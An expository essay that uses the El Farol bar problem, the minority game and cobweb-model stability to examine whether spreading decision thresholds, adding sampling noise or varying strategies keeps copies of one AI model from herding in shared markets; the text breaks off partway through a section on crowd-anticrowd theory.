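# Do differing decision thresholds stop copies of one AI model from herding in shared markets?

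## Crowding games and the problem of identical agents

In a crowding game, people choose between options at the same time, and an option gets worse as more people choose it. Drivers picking between two roads are playing one, as are traders who all try to leave the same investment on the same morning. Economists have studied these situations as congestion games since the 1970s, and physicists began studying them in the 1990s. Two examples, the El Farol bar problem and the minority game, became standard because they are easy to state and contain a problem that cleverness doesn't solve. Agents who reason alike choose the same option, which makes that option worse for all of them.

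This problem matters more in practice now that a company can run one AI model as thousands of copies, which may trade in one market or book from one pool of tickets. If the copies crowd in and out together, an obvious remedy is to give them different decision thresholds, so that each switches from one action to the other at a different forecast crowd, price or loss. Varied populations do better than uniform ones in the older games, which seems to support this remedy, but those populations mostly vary in something other than their thresholds.

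### The El Farol bar problem

The economist W. Brian Arthur based the problem on a bar in Santa Fe that offered Irish music on Thursday nights. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994), he imagined 100 people who each decide every week whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come, so each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 and stays at home if they expect more. They can't confer beforehand, and they know only the attendance in past weeks.

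In *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games*, Whitehead (2008) uses three payoffs: G for a good night at an uncrowded bar, S for staying at home and B for a bad night at a crowded bar, with G > S > B. The capacity is the largest number of people who can go with going still better than staying at home. Arthur's wording doesn't specify whether a night with exactly 60 people is good. In Whitehead's equilibria it is, so the capacity is 60.

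The bar can also stand for a market. *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, by De Martino and Marsili, describes a version in which 60 units of an asset are on sale each day, and each unit will be worth one euro by evening. Each of the 100 agents can invest one euro or nothing, and the price per unit in euros is the number of buyers divided by 60. Buyers make a profit if there are fewer than 60 of them and lose money if there are more.

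Arthur simulated the bar with agents who each had their own handful of "predictors", simple rules for forecasting attendance from past figures. One rule repeats last week's figure, another averages the last four weeks, and another subtracts last week's figure from 100. Each agent acted on whichever of its rules had recently been most accurate. Average attendance settled at 60, though attendance kept swinging around that level. At any moment, about 40% of the rules in use forecast a crowd above 60 and about 60% forecast one below, although the rules in each group kept changing.

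Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues, in *Statistical mechanics of competitive resource allocation using agent-based models*, attribute that average to the unbiased set of rules Arthur happened to choose, and say that other sets work less well. Arthur gave the extreme case, in which every available rule can only forecast below 60 and all 100 people turn up every week.

### The minority game

Challet and Zhang simplified the problem further in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. In their game, an odd number of players simultaneously choose side A or side B. Each player on the less popular side wins a point, and the others get nothing. The players then learn which side won, but not by how much.

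A strategy in this game is a table that assigns a side to every possible sequence of the last M winning sides. With M = 3, the table has eight rows, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible strategies. Each player receives a few random tables at the start, keeps a running score of how well each table would have done, and plays the one with the highest score.

Physicists often use a smoother payoff. They write each player's choice as +1 or −1 and let D be the sum of all the choices, which gives the margin between the two sides. Each player's payoff is minus its own choice times D, so players in the majority lose in proportion to the margin. The players' payoffs sum to −D². Bigger swings in either direction therefore mean bigger collective losses, so researchers focus more on the attendance variance (the variance over time of the number making a given choice) than on the average.

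### What equilibrium asks of identical players

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Both games have many equilibria in which nobody randomises. In El Farol, any 60 people may go while the other 40 stay home, which gives roughly 10²⁸ equilibria. In the minority game with 2k + 1 players, exactly k must be on one side. *The minority game* (Kets, 2007) gives the general count, which is 20 with only five players.

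All of these equilibria require players in the same position to do different things, but the rules don't specify who does what. Kets says players must "coordinate to differentiate". A shared habit or a well-known precedent helps people who want to meet, but is useless or even harmful to people who want to avoid each other.

In the only symmetric equilibrium, all players randomise with the same probability, chosen so that both actions have the same expected payoff. In the minority game that probability is one half. In El Farol it depends on the payoffs as well as the number of seats. Under Whitehead's condition, the chance that fewer than 60 of the other 99 people turn up must equal (S − B)/(G − B), where S, B and G are the payoffs from staying home, a bad night out and a good night out. If S is halfway between B and G, each person should go with probability just over 0.60. If S is nine tenths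 of the way from B to G, the probability drops to about 0.54. Chakraborti and colleagues give the probability as seats divided by customers, or 0.60 here, which is close in the first case and a little high in the second.

Now suppose that all 100 people follow the same deterministic policy, where a policy is an agent's whole mapping from what it sees to the probabilities of its actions. They all see the same attendance record, so they all make the same choice, and attendance is either 100 or 0. If the forecast is 45, everyone goes to the bar and the forecast is off by 55. If the forecast is 75, everyone stays home, though any one of them would have had a better time by going. A better forecasting rule wouldn't help, because the same thing happens with any deterministic rule they all share. *Evolutionary Minority Games* makes the same point from symmetry, arguing that a unique best action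 would be the same for every player, so every player would take it and lose.

The argument holds only if the agents see the same information and do not randomise. If a hundred people instead each go with probability 0.6, rolling separate dice, attendance averages 60 and usually lands within ten of that. The bar is still over capacity on a little under half of all nights, but attendance is far from 100 or 0. If one die decides for everybody, attendance goes back to all or nothing.

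Challet and Zhang came close to testing copies. They periodically replaced the worst player with a clone of the best one, which had the same strategy tables but had its scores reset to zero. When they allowed occasional mutations in the tables, the swings in attendance shrank over time. When they made the cloning perfect, the population filled with copies of a single player, which could still differ in their scores and therefore in their choices. Challet and Zhang reported "tremendous waste" in this case, which they showed in a plot of attendance without giving a figure. Their clones also chose by score, not at random. Even so, the experiment suggests that small differences in experience may not be enough to separate otherwise identical agents.

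### One threshold, many strategies

In both games every agent has the same threshold. Everyone in El Farol tolerates a crowd of up to 60, and everyone in the minority game wants to be in the smaller group. Whitehead states that the players have identical preferences. De Martino and Marsili use one comfort level for the whole population and make the agents differ by assigning them different strategies.

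Arthur's example shows how differences in strategy alone can divide a population. Last week's attendance was 35, and seven sample predictors turn the recent record into forecasts of 35, 65, 67, 49, 29, 22 and 76. With a common threshold of 60, agents acting on the four forecasts below 60 go, and agents acting on the three above it stay home.

Different thresholds could produce the same split on any single night. If everyone forecasts attendance of 49, the people who tolerate a larger crowd will go. Over many nights, though, when agents use different predictors, which agents go keeps changing, because a rule that forecasts high one week may forecast low the next. When everyone shares a forecast, the agent with the highest threshold is always the first to go as the forecast falls and the last to stay home as it rises. So evidence that varied strategies calm a crowd does not yet show that varied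 thresholds do.

A few researchers have varied the threshold itself. *Adapting to heterogeneous comfort levels* (2006) did so in an El Farol-type game. Sithebe (2021), in *Predicting Social Reopening Following COVID-19 Lockdown Using Bounded Rationality and Threshold Models*, replaced what she called Arthur's "single shared standard of comfortable attendance" with several distributions of comfort levels. Sithebe's agents still drew their own sets of predictors, so their strategies varied as well as their thresholds. Copies of one AI model may lack this variety in strategy.

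### What copies of one model share

Copies of an AI model run the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. A firm that deploys a trading assistant will also tend to give every copy the same standing instructions and data feed, and two firms that buy the same model may subscribe to the same news service.

Copies with identical weights can still follow different policies if their private inputs differ. One may work for a cautious client and another for a reckless one, or they may hold different portfolios or carry different notes from earlier sessions. Sampling noise can also make copies act differently. A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software around it draws one. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draw ranges; at zero, the software takes the most probable fragment. Copies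 at temperature zero with the same input behave almost exactly like the deterministic crowd that fills the bar or empties it. At higher temperatures they resemble the people who decide with dice, provided that the probabilities behind their choices are not close to 0 or 1.

Herding, in which many agents make the same choice at once, can arise in two ways, and the difference matters for copies. In herding by imitation, agents watch what others do and treat it as a reason to do the same. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) studies this kind of herding, using agents who act one after another and learn from the actions of those before them. When preferences differ, each type of agent may end up in its own herd. In herding by common response, agents receive the same information and react to it in the same way, without needing to watch each other. Chakraborti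 and colleagues use the word "herding" in this second sense.

Copies that decide simultaneously cannot imitate one another within a round, so hiding their orders from each other would not prevent a common response. De Martino and Marsili's work on the El Farol model illustrates the difference between imitation and a common response. They replaced the true attendance history with a random string that every agent received. The overall behaviour did not change as long as the agents' average inclination to go was near the bar's capacity. The agents still scored their strategies by how full the bar turned out to be, but the signal they reacted to contained no information about past choices and only had to be the same for all of them.

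### How much of the swing is shared

A calculation can separate the effect of the agents' independent randomness from the effect of their common response to shared information. Let A be the number of agents who go, and let h be everything they all see in the same form. Given h, agent i goes with probability pᵢ(h), independently of the others.

The variance of A then has two sources. For any particular h, an agent who goes with probability p contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and independent contributions add up. The expected attendance also moves whenever h changes. By the law of total variance, the whole is the average of the first plus the variance of the second:

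Var(A) = E[Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] + Var(Σ pᵢ(h))

For N copies with one common policy, every pᵢ is the same p, and the formula becomes

Var(A) = N·E[p(1 − p)] + N²·Var(p)

The first term is sampling noise, which grows with N, and the second is the common response, which grows with N². When p is constant, only the first term remains. This is the independent-choice benchmark, which researchers usually compare populations against. The table gives some examples. Where it lists two probabilities, each applies half the time.

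| Probability of going | Copies | Sampling term | Shared term | Standard deviation of attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0.60 | 100 | 24 | 0 | 4.9 |
| 0.55 or 0.65 | 100 | 23.75 | 25 | 7.0 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 100 | 4.75 | 2,025 | 45.1 |
| always 0.60 | 10,000 | 2,400 | 0 | 49 |
| 0.55 or 0.65 | 10,000 | 2,375 | 250,000 | 502 |

Ordinary behaviour can produce the third row. If 100 copies each go with probability 0.95 after a quiet week and 0.05 after a crowded one, attendance alternates between about 95 and about 5, even though each copy is randomising and has a sensible reason for its leaning. The last two rows matter more for large deployments. When the copies' shared probability of going varies by five percentage points either way, the variance in attendance roughly doubles among 100 copies but rises about a hundredfold among 10,000.

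Chakraborti and colleagues describe a simple minority game in which this happens to learners. All the agents start with the same score for side +1, lower it when that side was crowded, and choose the side with a probability that rises with the score. They see the same results, so their scores stay equal and their choices differ only through random draws. At low learning rates, the variance grows in proportion to N. Above a critical learning rate, each correction overshoots, the whole population swings from side to side, and the variance grows with N². Spreading out the agents' starting scores makes the swings smaller and raises the critical learning rate.

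The formula holds only if h includes everything the agents have in common, such as a random seed used by every copy or a news item that reaches half of them. A small variance also doesn't guarantee that attendance stays near capacity. If every copy goes with probability 0.9, attendance has a standard deviation of only 3, but the bar is overfull practically every night. De Martino and Marsili account for this by measuring the average squared distance from capacity, which is the variance plus the square of the average miss.

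Lasting differences between agents can do better than the benchmark. If 60 agents always go and 40 never go, expected attendance is still 60, but every pᵢ is 1 or 0, both terms vanish, and the bar is exactly full each week. Whitehead proved that a population with identical preferences can drift into such an arrangement. In Whitehead's model, agents are more likely to repeat actions that have given them higher payoffs, and in the long run they divide into those who always go and those who almost never do. Chance starts the division, but it lasts because each agent keeps its own record of payoffs. Copies of an AI model that start each round with no memory have no such record, and their sampling noise is drawn afresh each time.

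## How a spread of thresholds dampens the response to a shared forecast

Copies with no memory of earlier rounds can't sort themselves into those that usually attend and those that usually stay home. Whoever deploys them could sort them in advance by giving each copy its own fixed decision threshold. A small model, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows how much this would reduce swings in attendance. It gives every agent the same forecast, since that is when herding is hardest to prevent.

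### The response curve

Suppose everyone forecasts that a share x of the population will go to the bar. An agent goes if x is below its threshold and otherwise stays at home. Let F(x) be the share of agents whose thresholds are at or below x. Those agents stay at home, so turnout is

R(x) = 1 − F(x)

If every threshold is 0.6, this curve is a cliff, and the bar is either full or empty. Now let the thresholds spread evenly over a range of width w centred on 0.6. Within that range the curve becomes a straight slope:

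R(x) = (0.6 + w/2 − x)/w

With w = 0.4, the thresholds run from 40 to 80 people. A forecast of 50 brings 75 people, and each extra person in the forecast keeps another 2.5 at home. In general each extra person in the forecast keeps 1/w people at home, so a wider spread means a gentler response. (Where crowds attract people instead of repelling them, the curve slopes upwards, and spread thresholds can then start a cascade.)

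Agents who forecast well tend to end up with similar forecasts, even if they start with different rules, as Arthur's agents did. Cohen and Restrepo (2023), in *The Impact of Meta-Strategy on Attendance Dynamics*, gave each agent a random set of forecasting rules and had it use whichever rule had the smallest recent squared error. As the number of rules per agent grew, the agents' chosen rules converged on the single best one, and attendance could alternate between nobody and everybody. The agents predicted past attendance better but made worse use of the bar. Copies of one AI model with the same data feed may share a forecast from the start.

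### When the swings die out

The simplest forecast is last week's turnout. With that forecast, turnout stays constant only at a level x* where R(x*) = x*. If turnout differs from x* by d one week, it differs by −d/w the next. The deviation changes sign every week and shrinks only if w is greater than 1.

With w = 0.4, a turnout of 55 leads to 63, 44, 91, 0 and 100, and from then on the bar is empty one week and full the next. With w = 1.5, attendance approaches 54 even when it starts much further away, at 35, and the next five turnouts are 67, 46, 60, 50 and 57.

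A width above 1 is a demanding condition. At w = 1, thresholds run from 10 people to 110, and an agent with a threshold above 100 goes regardless of the forecast. So when everyone relies on last week's figure, an even spread of thresholds steadies attendance only if at least a tenth of the agents ignore the forecast.

Stability also depends on how many agents have thresholds close to the resting point. Swings grow if adding one person to the forecast changes more than one agent's decision. Suppose 60 agents have a threshold of 90 and the other 40 have a threshold of 30. Any forecast between 30 and 90 then brings exactly 60 people, so small errors disappear within a week. But if a large shock pushes one night's turnout above 90, nobody comes the next week, everybody comes the week after, and the alternation never stops.

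Economists know this condition from the cobweb model, in which farmers decide how much to plant based on last year's price, and the size of the crop then sets this year's price. According to *Cobweb Theorems with Production Lags and Price Forecasting*, prices converge only if supply responds to price less steeply than demand does. The ratio of the two slopes corresponds to 1/w.

An economist could easily miss this instability, as Poitras (2023) shows in *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations*. In the 1920s Henry Moore estimated supply and demand curves for American potatoes and assumed that the market would return to equilibrium after a disturbance. In 1930 Umberto Ricci showed that Moore's own estimates implied ever larger swings. In a later restatement of Moore's equations, the slopes are 0.801 for supply and 0.702 for demand. Their ratio is 1.14, which corresponds to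 a threshold spread of about 0.88, slightly too small for stability. Ricci also found that a slight change in the supply curve would make the swings steady or shrinking.

Agents can also make the response gentler by remembering more than one week. Suppose they put weight L on the latest turnout and the rest on their previous forecast. The next forecast is then

x′ = (1 − L)·x + L·R(x)

Near the resting point, each week multiplies the forecast's error by 1 − L − L/w. The error dies out if this number is above −1, which means

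w > L/(2 − L)

With L = 1, the condition is the same as before. The required width falls to one third of its earlier value with L = 0.5, and to one ninth with L = 0.2. The economist Marc Nerlove introduced this kind of forecast into the cobweb model. *Memory, Market Stability and the Nonlinear Cobweb Theorem* (Gaffney and Pearce, 2004) reports that he found it extended the range of stable markets.

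The table applies both conditions to 100 agents whose thresholds centre on 60.

| Width w | Range of thresholds | Resting attendance | Always go / never go | Forecast is last week's turnout | Half the weight on last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 to 70 | 58 | 0 / 0 | swings grow | swings grow |
| 0.4 | 40 to 80 | 57 | 0 / 0 | swings grow | swings die out |
| 1.0 | 10 to 110 | 55 | 10 / 0 | swings keep their size | swings die out |
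| 1.5 | −15 to 135 | 54 | 23 / 10 | swings die out | swings die out |

A long enough memory can sometimes stabilise a market on its own. In 1968 John Carlson proved that a linear cobweb market settles almost regardless of its slopes if producers forecast with the plain average of all past prices, which gives the latest price a weight of 1/n after n periods. Gaffney and Pearce extended the result to other weights that shrink towards zero, provided their sum is infinite. They also point out that convergence can be very slow, with an error that falls only in proportion to 1/n.

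The same reasoning shows that attendance settles for any positive spread of thresholds, however narrow. It fails for identical thresholds because they make the response curve jump, and the proofs need a curve without jumps. If all 100 agents have a threshold of 60 and forecast with the average of the whole record, the forecast converges to 60, but the bar is full on about 60% of nights and empty on the rest. Checking only the average would miss these swings. Memory reduces the spread of thresholds needed for attendance to settle, but does not remove the need for some spread.

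### Where attendance settles

The resting attendance in the table is always below 60, although the thresholds centre on 60. If everyone forecasts 60, only the half of the agents with higher thresholds go, so 50 people turn up and the forecast is wrong. The forecast that comes true lies between 50 and 60:

x* = (0.6 + w/2)/(1 + w)

This gives 0.571 at w = 0.4 and 0.54 at w = 1.5, and it approaches one half as the spread widens. The three to six empty seats are a small loss compared with a bar that alternates between empty and full. A designer could avoid that loss by centring the thresholds on 0.6 + 0.1w, which is 0.64 for the narrower spread and 0.75 for the wider one, so that exactly 60 agents have thresholds above 60.

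That correction also affects whether agents have any reason to keep the thresholds they were given. Suppose the thresholds are only assigned rules, and every agent enjoys the bar with up to 60 people. When 57 turn up, an agent that stayed at home because its threshold was 50 would have done better to go, and a learning agent might discover this and raise its threshold. When exactly 60 turn up, no agent can gain by switching, because one more guest would make the bar too crowded. If the agents actually differ in how much crowding they can stand, as people do, those that stay at home on a night with 57 guests are content with that choice.

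In *El Farol Revisited*, Luş, Aydın and colleagues found the same pull towards one half in an El Farol game where all agents shared one threshold. Agents picked from 76 forecasting rules, kept a rule while it gave the right decision, and replaced it at random when it failed. The researchers varied the shared threshold between runs. Average attendance matched the threshold only when the threshold was half the population. It was above lower thresholds and below higher ones.

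They suggest that the population behaves as if it perceived a different threshold from the one imposed on it. The response curve gives a simpler explanation. If forecasts scatter evenly around the true attendance, then on a night with exactly 60 people, half the agents will have forecast more than 60 and stayed at home, so 60 can't be the usual turnout. On any single night, scattered forecasts with one threshold give the same curve as one forecast with scattered thresholds. It is unclear whether the errors in that study were balanced in this way.

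Challet, Marsili and Ottino showed in *Shedding light on El Farol* that average attendance can match the bar's capacity even if the agents have no intelligence. If the bar holds 60 of 100 people, an agent that picks a forecasting rule at random from all conceivable rules will go on roughly 60% of nights, because about 60% of possible forecasts are below 60. The paper therefore uses the average squared distance between attendance and capacity.

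Their simulations had 60 seats, a varying number of agents, and strategies that recommended going half the time. With 120 agents, the average number told to go therefore equalled the number of seats. When agents remembered only two past outcomes, the swings in attendance were largest at this point, and learning agents did worse than agents who went at random. Having slightly more or fewer agents made the swings smaller. The peak shrank as memory lengthened and was gone once agents remembered six outcomes. Moving the threshold relative to what the strategies recommend can therefore reduce the swings in some crowds, even when every agent has the same threshold.

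### Fixed differences and fresh noise

Copies might not need different thresholds if each made its own random errors. Suppose every agent has a threshold of 60 but adds a new private error to the shared forecast for each decision. If the errors have the same spread as the thresholds had before, the probability of going at any forecast x is again R(x), so the average response, the resting point and the stability condition stay the same.

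For a given forecast, turnout varies around that average only with fresh errors. With fixed thresholds and a forecast of 54, the same 54 agents go every time. With fresh errors, each agent goes with probability 0.54, and turnout has a standard deviation of about 5 people. This variation also affects the following week, because a chance turnout of 60 becomes the next forecast and keeps more people at home. With w = 1.5 and a forecast equal to last week's turnout, this feedback raises the standard deviation to nearly 7.

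Language models call for a slightly different curve. A model that chooses between two possible answers gives each a score, and the probability of choosing one of them is a logistic function of the gap between the scores. If that gap grows in proportion to how far the forecast is below 0.6, then

P(go) = 1/(1 + exp((x − 0.6)/s))

where s sets the amount of noise. A higher temperature setting means a larger s.

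With s = 0.05, an agent goes with probability 0.73 if it expects 55 people and 0.27 if it expects 65. That is too little randomness to keep attendance stable. Near the resting point of 58, each extra person in the forecast lowers expected turnout by 4.9, so when agents use last week's attendance as their forecast, turnout soon swings between almost nobody and almost everybody. With s = 0.3, the resting point is about 54.5, and each extra person in the forecast lowers expected turnout by only 0.83. The swings then die out slowly, each 83% as large as the one before. They die out only if s is above about 0.25.

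Noise on that scale makes the agents poor decision-makers. With s = 0.3, an agent that expects everyone to come still goes 21% of the time, and one that expects an empty bar stays home 12% of the time. Chance disturbances also fade so slowly that the standard deviation of attendance is between 8 and 9 people, compared with 5 if each person went with a constant probability. Fixed thresholds with the same logistic spread would produce the same average curve, but attendance would settle without random variation. Out of 100 agents, 21 would always go and 12 would never go.

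A spread of thresholds can also be combined with decision noise. Suppose the thresholds are spread over a width of w = 1.5 and each copy has decision noise of s = 0.05, which was too little to stabilize a crowd with one threshold. Most copies' thresholds are now so far from the forecast that the noise rarely changes their decisions. For N copies, the noise adds a variance of about N·s/w on a given night. With 100 copies, that is 3.3, or a standard deviation of 1.8 people. Modest sampling noise would therefore do little harm to a population with well-spread thresholds.

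With fixed thresholds, the same agents go every week once attendance settles, and the others never do. Fresh noise avoids this by giving everyone a turn. If each copy acts for a different client, a fixed spread means some clients always get a place and others never do.

### Simulations with differing thresholds

Very little published work varies the threshold between agents in an El Farol game. The main examples are two papers by physicists that share an author, and a short conference paper. In the conference paper, Sithebe (2021) wrote that the result of varied thresholds was "not yet known", although *Adapting to heterogeneous comfort levels* had analysed such a game fifteen years earlier. Newer extensions often do not vary the threshold. In *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026) modelled a bar that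 uses AI to set its prices, but they gave all customers the same crowding limit and credited the diversity of predictors with preventing cycles.

Sithebe's simulation comes closest to the response curve. Each of 100 agents drew ten forecasting rules at random from a pool of 100 and followed whichever had been most accurate. The simulation started from 90 days of Canadian shopping data and ran for another 180 days under three sets of thresholds. Average attendance was close to 50 in every case, but the swings differed:

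| Thresholds | Standard deviation of attendance |
|---|---|
| all at 50 | 12.9 |
| 20 agents at 25, 60 at 50, 20 at 75 | 11.7 |
| five agents at each of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 100 | 3.5 |

Fifty repeat runs of each case gave similar figures. If 100 people each decided independently to go with probability one half, the standard deviation of attendance would be 5. Attendance varied far more than this when agents had identical thresholds, and less when their thresholds were widely spread. Sithebe notes that the most cautious people lost the use of the space, a drawback of steadier attendance that the model above would suggest.

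Differing thresholds alone can't explain the figure of 3.5. With those thresholds, when a shared forecast rises by five people, five more agents stay home, which is the borderline case where swings neither grow nor shrink. Sithebe's agents also had different forecasting rules, many of them averages over several days, and these probably explain part of the result.

As the middle row of the table shows, dividing the copies into three groups with very different thresholds reduced the swings by less than a tenth, probably because 60 agents still had the same threshold.

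The response curve shows how large such a block can safely be. Suppose 100 agents use last week's attendance as their forecast, with some sharing a threshold of 60 and the others having thresholds spread over a width of 1.5. With a block of 10, attendance settles near 57 and the whole block goes every week. With a block of 30, attendance alternates between about 25 and 81. The limit is 20, because at a forecast just under 60, half of the other 80 agents go and the block brings the total to 60. With any larger block, too many agents go when the forecast is just under 60 and too few go when it is just over, so no forecast comes true.

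In the two physics papers, agents decide using random strategy tables, as in the minority game, rather than by comparing a forecast with a threshold. Each agent uses its comfort level to score its strategies, so an agent that tolerates crowds counts "go" as correct on some nights when a less tolerant agent would count it as a mistake.

In this setting, *Adapting to heterogeneous comfort levels* found that even a minute spread in comfort levels sharply reduced the swings and removed the abrupt change in behaviour that a population with one comfort level shows as it grows. The paper derives this result mathematically and confirms it with numerical experiments. The model measures comfort levels and their spread in units that grow with the square root of the population, so one unit is only about 50 people in a crowd of 10,000.

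The agents in the physics model already have different strategies, and small differences in scoring, far smaller than the response curve requires, are enough to stop them from switching strategies together. Copies that share one forecast and one decision rule lack this variety, so the result doesn't show that tiny differences in threshold would stop them from herding.

In the calculation above, fresh noise leaves more scatter than fixed differences do, but it may be more useful among agents that learn. *Dynamics of the Batch Minority Game with Inhomogeneous Decision Noise* describes an earlier result for the minority game, that when agents choose between their strategies with some randomness, swings that were larger than random choice would produce can become smaller than that. This is probably because the noise breaks up crowds of agents that would otherwise switch strategies at the same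 time. Agents that don't learn don't switch strategies in this way, so noise gives them only the extra scatter.

In *On the transition to efficiency in Minority Games*, Galla and De Martino (2007) gave a share of the agents the same comfort level, 1/2, and spread the others evenly between 0 and 1. If any of the agents were identical, even 10%, average attendance matched the average comfort level once there were enough agents relative to the number of past situations they could tell apart. Without identical agents, it never quite matched.

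A block of identical agents thus helped the population get its average right. However, Galla and De Martino plotted only the average, and Challet and colleagues associate getting the average right with large swings in the game with one common comfort level. An identical block may well bring some of those swings back, but nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

None of these simulations gave every agent the same forecasting rule. The case closest to copies of one model is identical forecasters with different thresholds, and for that case the argument still depends on the response curve.

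Experiments with people offer some indirect evidence. In a market entry game, each player decides whether to enter a market, and entry pays less the more players enter. *Coordination and learning behavior in large groups with asymmetric players* describes two such studies in which players had different entry costs. The total number of entrants was very close to the equilibrium prediction, but the equilibrium was worse at predicting which kinds of player would enter, and it did not explain why players with equal costs behaved differently. A learning model explained the overall pattern better. In that model, players started with different personal cutoffs and adjusted them through experience.

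Seale and Olson, in *Market Entry Decisions In An Experimental Game Setting*, likewise found that entry closely matched market capacity, and that introducing differences between players did little to change this. Their players also varied considerably in how they decided when to enter. People's cutoffs seem to differ whether or not the experimenter assigns different ones, so these studies can't show how a group with identical cutoffs would behave.

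## How diverse strategies reduce swings in the minority game

Different strategies can also keep agents from crowding, even when the agents share one threshold. In the minority game, agents differ only in how they turn past results into a choice. In some populations, this difference makes the swings much smaller than if each agent flipped a coin independently. In others, the swings are several times larger than with coin flips, although the agents draw their strategies in the same way. The size of the swings depends on how many agents end up using the same strategy at once, and copies are the extreme case because they all use the same one.

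### Three rounds with five agents

Each agent in the minority game holds a few random strategy tables and plays the one with the best record, tossing a coin if its best tables are tied. N is the number of agents, and S is the number of tables each one holds. A table has one row for each possible history, meaning a sequence of the last M winning sides, so it has 2ᴹ rows. After each round, every table with the winning side in the row for that round's history gains a point, whether or not its owner used it. Physicists therefore call these points virtual scores.

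With M = 1, the history is just the last winning side, so only four tables exist: always A, always B, repeat (join the side that just won) and switch (join the other side). Here are five agents with two tables each. All scores start at zero, and A won the round before the first.

| Agent | Its tables | Round 1 (A won last) | Round 2 (B won last) | Round 3 (A won last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always A, repeat | A | B | A |
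| 2 | always B, switch | B | B | B |
| 3 | repeat, switch | A | A | B |
| 4 | always A, switch | A | A | B |
| 5 | always B, repeat | B | B | B |
| Winner | | B | A | A |

In round 1 all scores are tied, so coin tosses decide for agents 3, 4 and 5. B wins, and "always B" and "switch" each gain a point. In round 2 agents 1 and 2 must break ties. A wins, and "always A" and "switch" each gain a point. Round 3 has the same history as round 1. Agents 3 and 4 now prefer "switch", which would have won in round 1, and move to B. This puts four of the five agents on B, so only one wins.

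Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, describe the same cycle in large populations. The first time a history occurs, the agents split roughly in half. The next time, an agent with two tables avoids the side that won only if both tables list the other side for that history, which is true of one agent in four. About 75% of the agents therefore choose the side that won before, and lose. Every table has now gained one point from this history, so the preference disappears and the cycle starts again.

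### From crowding back to coin flips

The 75% figure assumes that an agent's two tables are tied except for that one row. With longer histories, other rows also make the tables' scores differ, so a single point is less likely to change which table leads. Manuca, Li and colleagues use this in *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games* to estimate when the crowding should stop.

About 2ᴹ rounds pass before a given history returns. In that time the gap between two tables' scores wanders like a random walk, so the chance that one point still decides between them is roughly 1/√(2ᴹ). About N/√(2ᴹ) agents then move together. Ordinary chance variation in the split is about √N, so the crowd stands out only if N/√(2ᴹ) is larger than √N, which means that 2ᴹ must be smaller than N. The argument is rough, but it picks out the right quantity:

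α = 2ᴹ/N

Savit and his co-authors ran 32 games at each memory length, with 101 agents holding two tables each. With short memories, the swings were far larger than if the agents had chosen by coin flip. They were smallest at M = 6, then rose slowly back towards the coin-flip level as memory grew longer. When they changed the number of agents and plotted the variance per agent against α, the number of histories per agent, the results fell on nearly one curve.

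An earlier estimate put the lowest point of the curve near α = 0.5, but it was based only on whole-number values of M. With 101 agents, M = 5 gives α = 0.32 and M = 6 gives 0.63. Manuca's team tested values in between, such as M = 5.4, by ignoring the oldest result in some rows, which merges pairs of histories. They found a broad minimum and put the turning point near 0.35.

Challet, Marsili and Zecchina then solved the game mathematically for very large populations in *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents* and got 0.3374 for two tables per agent. *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, by the same three researchers, gives a value of about S/2 − 0.66 for S tables, which is 0.84 for three tables and 1.34 for four. Agents with more tables therefore need more histories to avoid crowding, because they are more likely to find a table that fits the latest results.

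The table shows the size of the effect for 101 agents with two strategy tables each. The ranges for M = 2 and M = 3 come from approximate formulas for crowded games, and the figures for M = 6 and M = 10 come from the mathematical solution.

| Memory M | Histories | α | Standard deviation of the number on one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.04 | 10 to 14 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.08 | 7 to 10 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.63 | 2.4 |
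| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 4.8 |
| coin flips | | | 5.0 |

At the critical value, the solution gives a variance of about 11% of the coin-flip level. (Savit's group counts the agents on one side, so coin flips have a variance of N/4. Challet's group adds up choices of +1 and −1, so the variance is N. The ratio to coin flips is the same either way.) In their El Farol paper, Challet and colleagues found the same phases for a bar of any capacity, provided that the share of table entries that mean "go" matches the share of people the bar can seat, which is 60% for 60 seats and 100 people.

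Variety among the tables is not enough to produce the best results. Manuca and his co-authors also ran the game with only one table per agent, so that nobody could learn. The swings then averaged close to the coin-flip level but varied widely between runs. Random differences were enough to prevent a herd, but to do better than coin flips, agents also had to be able to switch tables in response to results. The mathematical solution implies that at the critical value, about two thirds of the agents eventually settle on one table and stop switching.

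Which agents do best also depends on α. Above the critical value, the agents whose tables were least like everyone else's won most. In the crowded phase, being unlike the others made no difference, and the agents whose own two tables were most alike won most. Manuca and colleagues explain that such agents can't respond much to misleading results, so they don't herd with the others.

### Crowds and anticrowds

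Physicists from Oxford and Hong Kong explained the curve by counting how many agents use each table. Two tables are opposites if they differ in every row, as "repeat" and "switch" do. One user of "repeat" and one user of "switch" always choose different sides, so together they add nothing to the margin. If many agents use a table (the crowd) and few use its opposite (the anticrowd), the anticrowd cancels only a small part of the crowd.

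Johnson and Hui (2003), in *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Collective Dynamics in Competitive, Multi-Agent Populations and Networks*, turn this into a formula. Let D again be the margin between the two sides, n the number of agents using a table, and n′ the number using its opposite. Then

average of D² = sum over all opposite pairs of (n − n′)²

The derivation uses a reduced set of tables in which any two are either opposites or agree in half of their rows. For M = 2, this set has eight of the 16 possible tables. If all histories occur equally often, tables that agree in half of their rows contribute independently, so their variances add. Restricting the agents to this set hardly changes the swings.

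In round 3 of the example, agents 2, 3 and 4 use "switch", nobody uses "repeat", and "always A" and "always B" have one user each. The formula gives (3 − 0)² + (1 − 1)² = 9, which matches a split of four against one.

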